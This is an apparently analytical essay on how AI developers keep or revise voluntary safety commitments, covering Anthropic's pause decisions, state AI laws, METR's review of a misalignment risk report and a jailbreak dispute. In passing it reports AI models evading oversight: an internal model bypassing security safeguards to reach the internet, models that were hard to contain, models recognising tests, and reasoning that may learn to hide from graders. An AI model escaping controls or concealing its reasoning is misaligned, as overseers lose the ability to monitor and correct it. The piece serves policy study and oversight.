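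Another goal was easier to meet than it sounded, because Anthropic could meet it without committing to further work. It promised a report on how long it should retain customers' data and, within six weeks of the report, either a new goal or an announcement that it would not set one. It finished the report in March and announced in May that it would set no new goal, because the work would advance through other internal processes. Anthropic also had until 1 October to complete measures for keeping Claude in line with its constitution. It retired that goal on 19 October, acknowledging that it had tested its arguments about the model's alignment less extensively than it had intended.

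Anthropic has sometimes done more than its policy required. The RSP in force at the beginning of 2026 required it to make a detailed case about misalignment risks only after a model crossed a threshold for automated research. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that the possibility was becoming difficult to rule out. A few months earlier, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and in February it published the one for Opus 4.6. Keeping that promise took staff time but did not require the company to hold back a product.

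Anthropic also faces a disputed allegation that it was late to publish a discussion of Claude Mythos Preview's risks that the RSP required. Employees could use an early version of the model from 24 February 2026, and the company published its assessment 42 days later, on 7 April. If the 30-day limit in the July version of the RSP already applied in the spring, whether Anthropic was late depends on when it determined that the model posed significantly greater risks, and the company controls the timing of that determination. In May, it changed how it handles these updates on individual models.

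### Testing at OpenAI and documentation at Google

Most complaints about OpenAI's testing concern haste. In July 2024, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski reported in the Washington Post that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into a single week that May to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release (*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*). OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

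In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that testers who once had months now had days. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told her that some of its dangerous capabilities had been discovered only after two months. Criddle also reported that OpenAI had committed to training customised versions of its models to see how far someone could misuse them, but had done this only in a limited way and with an older, weaker model. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

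These reports rely heavily on unnamed people, and OpenAI disputes what they imply. They also show how a company can keep a commitment while putting less work into it. OpenAI had committed to running tests before release, but not to spending a particular number of weeks on them. If automated tests find as much in a few days as people used to find in months, nothing has been lost. Checking this would require comparing the two methods on the same model, as Anthropic later did with its automated attacker.

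OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in the same month as Criddle's report. This version added an escape clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The clause is narrower than a general right to match rivals, and outsiders would at least learn from the public notice that OpenAI had used it. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the other conditions.

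In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety tests. Google's best-known departure from its commitments came with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the short document describing a model and its tests, until mid-April. Google said the first release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available.

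In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments in its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The three-week delay may have done no harm, but calling a model experimental could excuse a much longer one, because the company decides when a model stops being experimental. The label also didn't change the risks to people who used the model in March.

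| Date | Commitment | What the company did | Kind of departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic: test every three months, with proper elicitation and a sixfold margin | Finished three days late; omitted some techniques; did not establish the margin in one field | Missed |
| 2024 | Anthropic: use the autonomy tasks named in the policy | Used others without amending the policy | Reinterpreted |
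| May 2024 | OpenAI: test GPT-4o before release | Reportedly tested it in one week | Disputed |
| March 2025 | Google: publish a safety report on a significant new model | Published it about three weeks after an "experimental" release | Reinterpreted |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: meet the ASL-3 security standard | Excluded more insiders eight days before activation | Rewritten before it applied |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Removed the promise | Rewritten before it applied |
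| Spring 2026 | Anthropic: publish a discussion of Mythos Preview's risks | Published it 42 days after staff began using the model | Disputed |
| May 2026 | Anthropic: finish the first phase of its extreme-security project | Moved the date by four and a half months | Rewritten before it applied |
| October 2026 | Anthropic: complete its measures on Claude's constitution | Completed most of them and retired the goal | Missed in part |

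### Scores on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often companies keep their promises, which a list of known departures doesn't show. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. The companies were the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024.

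The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, and the other five averaged a little over half.

These scores depend on what companies disclosed as well as what they did. A company with excellent security and no public account of it would score zero, and companies have some reason to keep quiet about their defences. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form others can verify. This is reasonable even for security, since a company can publish which standard it meets or who audited it without telling attackers how to get in.

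OpenAI's high score is compatible with the complaints about hurried testing, because public documents can show that a company tested its model and reported the results, but not whether the testers had enough time. The scores are also poor evidence of whether companies honor promises that are hard to keep, because none of the White House commitments required a company to withhold a model. A signatory could have scored 100% without ever delaying a launch for safety.

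### The pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

In its first RSP, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying deployment if it became able to build more powerful models before it could meet the safety requirements for them. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause. During a pause, it would work on the missing safeguards, and its partners would keep the models they already had.

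In October 2024 Anthropic restated the commitment in terms of risk, saying it would not train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk at an acceptable level. The commitment lasted until 24 February 2026, and Anthropic never had to pause because of it. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready when Opus 4 needed them, but Anthropic did not know how to build the next set, against state-backed attackers, in time.

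Anthropic explained the removal as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused alone, its least careful rivals would set the field's pace, and the developer that paused would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

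The removal reopened the argument over whether a promise binds anyone if its author can revise it. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. But he accepted that people had easily formed the impression that the company was committing to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

Anthropic had dropped the arrangements meant to keep it physically able to pause, and Mowshowitz feared that it would no longer be prepared for a pause or even consider one. He also complained that the new policy had no gate before deployment, so the company could "just release things". A firm that signs contracts and raises money on the assumption that its next model will arrive on time may be unable to afford a pause, even if its leaders want one.

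In April Anthropic clarified in the RSP that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic said this had always been true. Within two months, pausing had gone from being required under stated conditions to being optional.

### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that the industry had to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that prevention could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic was taking several steps at once, which is why news reports described the announcement variously as a delay to a model, a pause in training and a pause in releases.

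The first step concerns pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. The second step concerns models it has already trained. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse, which has delayed some launches. The third step is a waiting period before Anthropic uses a new model to help build the next one.

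| What Anthropic is holding back | For how long | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next generation | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| General release of new frontier models | No date announced | Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve |
| Use of a new frontier model for research on improving future models | 14 days after training | The period runs out, though Anthropic may lengthen it |

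*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay does not affect models already on sale and that Anthropic is continuing its research on new models. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from model-building teams to work on alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

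Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic may already have known about its finding when Amodei published his essay. If so, the company had fresh evidence of danger when it chose to wait, though this would not contradict Amodei, since discovering what a model can do is different from a breach or an accident.

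The RSP does not appear to have required any of the three steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls them "voluntary and unilateral" and writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise them over time. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists the July version of the RSP as the latest. In that version, the measures planned for a model that crosses the automated research threshold do not include a pause in training or release.

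The July version also contains commitments that depend on what competitors do, but Anthropic describes the new waiting period as unilateral, so it probably does not come from those. Anthropic's declaration on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research may still have influenced the decision. The waiting period came only weeks later, as Constantin notes, and it addresses the same danger, AI that speeds up its own development.

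### A pause without a promise

In some respects, Anthropic did in November what it had promised in 2023. It delayed training to work on the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, while customers could still use the models they had. It did this without having to prove that a particular model had crossed a threshold, which had been the hardest part of applying the old rule. Mowshowitz had feared that a pause would no longer even be considered, and so far this has gone better than he expected.

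The decision also fits poorly with the explanation Anthropic gave in February. If a company cannot pause while others move ahead, it should not have been able to pause nine months later, in what Amodei himself describes as a race. The best answer is that a company may be able to pause for six weeks but not for the year or more that protection against state-backed attackers might have taken. Anthropic also wasn't quite alone in pausing. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

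But Anthropic chose to pause, so it can also choose when to resume. Under the old policy, it would have had to either put the safeguards described there in place before continuing or publicly amend the policy. Now, according to Amodei, it will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Neither that condition nor the one for the classifiers includes a standard that outsiders could check, so if Anthropic begins pretraining on 15 January, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether it has reached the level of security it was waiting for.

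The company could also revise the old promise, but that took more effort. Karnofsky needed a year to remove it, while the company's leaders can end the November pause simply by deciding to. They have already announced the month in which they expect to make that decision.

Amodei writes in his essay that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is broader than the commitment in the first RSP because it has no exception for competitors, but it takes effect only if Anthropic's leaders stop believing that AI can be built safely.

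How much the pause shows about costly commitments depends on how much it hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company had been listed for less than two weeks, and investors may have had other reasons for buying, but there is no sign that they punished it.

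The effect on the technology may also be small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress from his organisation, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how long each step would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate for the six-week pretraining delay was two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because research continues during the delay.

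Lifland expects the waiting period to have a larger effect than the pretraining delay, which happens only once, while the wait applies to each new model. He estimates that if Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

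Lifland's organisation would prefer to halt AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement, so he has reason to find a six-week delay inadequate. His figures also depend on an uncertain model. But they don't contradict Amodei's assessment, because six weeks can greatly affect a company's market position while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar distinction about Anthropic's record. Amodei claims that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does the right thing despite short-term harm to itself and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders cannot always tell when circumstances forced its decision. The November pause fits this description. It is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a modest delay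 they chose themselves, but weak evidence about whether they would accept a long one that let a competitor overtake them.

### Staff concerns and the framework on pace

Anthropic's leaders made this decision under pressure from inside and outside the company. Six days before the announcement, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

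Staff were also debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The November steps were better suited to the risks of internal models than a simple ban on releases would have been, because the delay in pretraining and the waiting period affect what Anthropic does with models it never releases.

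Employees' worries differed. Lotz describes a view among some Anthropic staff that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Others strongly disagree, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. A policy that relies on staff judgment is therefore in the hands of people who disagree about where the technology should lead.

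Several safety researchers had already broken with Anthropic. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself. Nolan reports that one speaker was Jacob Coxon, an employee who had resigned over safety. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

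The order of events suggests that this pressure contributed to the pause but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic had been moving staff to safety work for months and Amodei had called for a slowdown in September. If it did contribute, it worked much as Karnofsky had hoped informal pressure would when he gave up the threat of a mandatory pause. But employees can apply such pressure only while they know what the company is doing and are willing to object, and outsiders can apply it only when somebody tells them.

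Anthropic has set itself one written goal on the pace of AI development. In October it added to its Roadmap a policy framework for targeting that pace, due on 15 January 2027. Its existing proposals aim to stop the deployment of dangerous systems, but the company now thinks governments may also need to control speed directly, because automated research could outpace laws or safety measures. Anthropic can meet the goal either by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it decided against one.

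The framework is meant to give policymakers options, and the goal as written doesn't limit Anthropic's own pace. The goal is due in the same month that the company expects to begin pretraining its next models. Unless Anthropic amends the RSP before then, it will have no written standard for deciding whether it is safe enough to start.

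## Outside enforcement by law, audit and external review

Anthropic's policy gives nobody outside the company the power to stop it from starting its next training run too early. Regulators and independent evaluators are beginning to gain some influence over such decisions. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework, and outside researchers now publish reviews of what Anthropic says about its risks. Enforcement could make written practices more binding than they were when each company judged its own compliance. It could also make those practices harder to change, or lead companies to put less in writing.

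### What the laws and the European code require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

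*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires the companies it covers to publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards they apply, their use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The companies set the thresholds and choose the safeguards themselves, but they must then follow what they have written.

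The company may also rewrite its framework. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's pause commitment had been part of a framework under SB 53, the company could still have removed it by meeting these requirements. The state's own definitions are more likely than a company's rules to become outdated, since better algorithms could make a model dangerous with fewer than 10^26 operations. Legislators anticipated this and told California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

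When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also sends the office a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months, but the public cannot see these summaries. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

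Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft required outside audits starting in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law has no such requirement. A later California Legislature analysis records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed assessments of internal models from public disclosure.

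New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. The trade publication The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

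The European Union specifies more of the process. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. One way to meet them is to follow the safety and security chapter of the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the chapter agrees to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must define measurable risk tiers and go ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Normally it must bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when it cannot find anyone qualified.

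The company still chooses the tiers, but it can face larger fines than in California. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach the act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

| Text | When it applies | What it fixes | Outside checks |
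|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | From January 2026 | The subjects of a framework, which the company must then follow | No audit duty |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publication of a framework and deadlines for reporting incidents | No annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar to California | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code, safety chapter | Published July 2025; fines under the AI Act possible since August 2026 | Four risks to assess, and a process for deciding whether to go ahead | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions |

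### A reason to promise less

Suppose one company promises ten days of expert red-teaming before each release and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both test for eight days, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Its lawyers would have good reason to recommend the second company's wording. Precise rules already made lapses easier to spot when the commitments were voluntary, and under SB 53 those lapses can also lead to a fine.

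The $1 million fine is too small to deter companies much, since it is about 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company with these duties. An official finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more, particularly with customers and investors who had relied on those rules.

Anthropic offers a test of whether enforcement leads to weaker promises. Williams and Freund note that it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, while the RSP continues as its voluntary policy. California can seek a penalty if Anthropic breaks the compliance framework, but probably not merely because it departs from the RSP. However, SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. This could cover claims in the RSP or a Risk Report unless they were reasonable and made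 in good faith.

"Catastrophic risk" also means different things in the RSP and the compliance framework. The RSP uses the phrase in its plain sense of a danger of disaster on an enormous scale, such as the destabilisation of global systems. The compliance framework has to satisfy SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

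The legal definition is broader in one way, because it could cover an incident that seriously injured 60 people without causing global instability. But it leaves out damage that accumulates over many small incidents and, apparently, cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help. California's definition may therefore miss, as the RSP did, part of the danger that led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. Even with numerical thresholds, somebody must still judge which risks are foreseeable and material.

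Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, sees the compliance framework as a step backwards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker framework of this kind, and that it contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". SB 53 allows this because it requires a company to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, but doesn't require any particular protection. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied to Calvin by defending both the compliance framework and the rewritten RSP as necessary for flexibility. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

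Karnofsky started arguing for the RSP rewrite in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the California law. That timing doesn't support the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic weakened the RSP because California was about to enforce it. Anthropic's separate compliance framework is better evidence that enforcement changes what companies write, since it keeps the company's legal duties apart from its more ambitious statements.

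There is a good argument for keeping legal requirements separate from voluntary commitments. A law that sets a minimum leaves a company free to try something more demanding in a voluntary document, and legislators can copy whatever works. If every sentence in the RSP could lead to a lawsuit, Anthropic would be less likely to include untested ideas. The August Risk Report supports this argument. California law would have let Anthropic keep its assessment of internal models confidential, but the company published an account of Model 2 anyway. It also disclosed practices that a cautious lawyer might have left out. Mowshowitz lists several, including training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and exposing a model's written reasoning to pressure from grading, which might teach the model to hide what it is thinking.

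The argument works only if lawmakers raise the minimum when an experiment succeeds, and companies try to influence that decision too. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz thought the bill would override so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wants to become law.

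About six weeks later, Amodei outlined more ambitious legislation. Besides limits on the speed of AI development, he wants laws to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. If Congress adopted that outline, some of what Anthropic now does voluntarily would become the legal minimum for other companies too. The leaked draft shows that Anthropic was also willing to circulate a weaker proposal.

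### METR's review of the August Risk Report

On 20 October, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, although no state law required one and the RSP calls for one only in narrow circumstances. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals.

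In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably don't have strong abilities they are concealing, and that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do without anyone having noticed. A model might still behave badly only in certain situations, but Anthropic expects its monitoring and other barriers to limit the damage. The company also lists reasons it might be wrong, for example that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

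METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had removed from the public version. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from the company but did not change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. An argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, and about two weeks later METR estimated that Anthropic's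 models were improving roughly twice as fast as before.

The redactions also made Anthropic look safer, because the examples it withheld from the public version had led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report could not have known that it gave too favourable an impression. METR was able to correct that impression without publishing the examples.

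When a company redacts a document required by SB 53, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, and the original is available for a later investigation. But readers can't tell whether the missing information would make them more or less worried. Judging that takes a reviewer who has read both versions.

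### Whether expert review brings judgment back

METR's reviewers could accept Anthropic's conclusion and still reject much of the support for it, since they did not have to give a yes-or-no verdict on a threshold. Such a review brings back some of the judgment that preset tests left out, and gives it to people who are not trying to launch a model.

Review can also improve a company's argument. In May 2026 METR published its assessment of how Anthropic's February Risk Report had handled automated research. METR had first found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the section, and expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version. Missing a threshold would not have led to this correction, because the fault was in the reasoning.

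Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which METR wrote. It again provided an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR thought the company had generally represented its evidence clearly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators could state that no redacted information was important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

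In November, after Anthropic heavily redacted the assessment of its research speed, readers had to take part of it on trust. The terms of the assessment at least allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. This gave readers a better idea of how much they were taking on trust.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the misalignment review, explains why the company prefers this arrangement to full publication. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. METR's October reviewers had started before the announcement and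 did not have this access.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Until recently, they often received only the finished model, shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model may already have done damage during internal use or interfered with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't examine by questioning the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo has been preparing to do this work and would benefit if companies agreed, but METR's difficulty in judging Anthropic's monitoring from a document supports Apollo's argument.

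However, embedded evaluators depend on the company for access and cannot stop a launch. There are also few of them. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that broader external review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied that a promise to hire such organisations would help create them. Illinois's audit requirement may have the same effect once it begins in 2028.

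An annual audit could be much narrower than METR's reviews. The RSP already provides for a third party to check every year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. An auditor can confirm from records that a company published a report on time and with the right executives' approval. That is useful, but the August report could have passed such an audit and still failed to persuade METR that Anthropic would notice a dangerously misaligned model. If Illinois's auditors check only procedures, companies may put more effort into record-keeping than into the quality of their arguments.

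### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, the US government placed both models under export controls. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

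According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted because it had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution. The classifiers have a deliberate safety margin, so they refuse some probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had bypassed the classifiers only for requests within that margin, not for the dangerous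 requests it was meant to help catch.

The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often. The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

A finding that Anthropic considered minor had kept its newest public model off the market for more than two weeks. The company had an obvious interest in calling the finding minor, but it also identified a real gap. The industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, so developers could not tell which reports to deal with first and governments had no standard for when to act. Anthropic began drafting a shared severity measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its initial proposal scores a jailbreak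 on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
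| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

The first criterion comes almost directly from the dispute. Anthropic's main argument for restoring Fable 5 was that other models could do the same things, and under the proposed scale that fact would give the Amazon jailbreak a low score for capability gain. If the government had accepted the scale in advance, Anthropic would have had a much stronger case against the suspension. Rules written after an incident tend to develop this way, because the people involved have just learned which facts they disagreed about and organize the new rule around them.

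A shared scale would still be better than negotiating for two weeks over a single report. Other companies and government testers could check whether a weaker model gives the same help, whereas they can do little with one company's assurance that a jailbreak is minor. But comparing a jailbreak's help with existing tools creates the same problem as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Each powerful model that reaches the market becomes part of the baseline, so the same dangerous help scores lower once several models provide it.

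The June proposal did not say how to combine the four scores or what total should lead a government to restrict a model. Anthropic promised to start deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already being used to devastate power grids or banks. It also set up a HackerOne programme for reports about Fable 5 and planned a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. For future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it offered the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards. Anthropic wanted such rules to become law for every frontier developer.

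The scale suits the incident that led to it, because a cyberattacker gains a lot from a technique that works against many targets. It may suit biological weapons less well. A jailbreak that revealed one crucial step in making a pathogen would score low for breadth but could still be more dangerous than one that helped find a hundred ordinary software bugs.

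## Effects of codified safety rules in surgery, spaceflight and industry

AI companies and legislators are mostly writing rules for disasters that have not happened, so they have almost no data on whether the rules reduce harm. Hospitals, space agencies and industrial firms have worked under written safety rules for decades, and researchers in those fields have counted deaths, watched staff at work and reconstructed accidents.

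### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery in 2008, and a group of researchers condensed them into a 19-item checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Many items are routine, such as confirming who the patient is and counting the sponges. Others are meant to get people talking, so everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon, the anaesthesia staff and the nurses say what worries them about the operation.

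*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported a test of the checklist at eight hospitals, from large ones in Toronto and London to a rural one in Tanzania with three operating rooms. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third. Within weeks, Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide checklist programme. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted one, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

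| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in a WHO programme | 101, nearly all that offered surgery in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Use of the list | Staff took all six measured safety steps for 34% of patients before and 57% after | Hospitals reported using the list in 92% of operations at first and at least 98% later |

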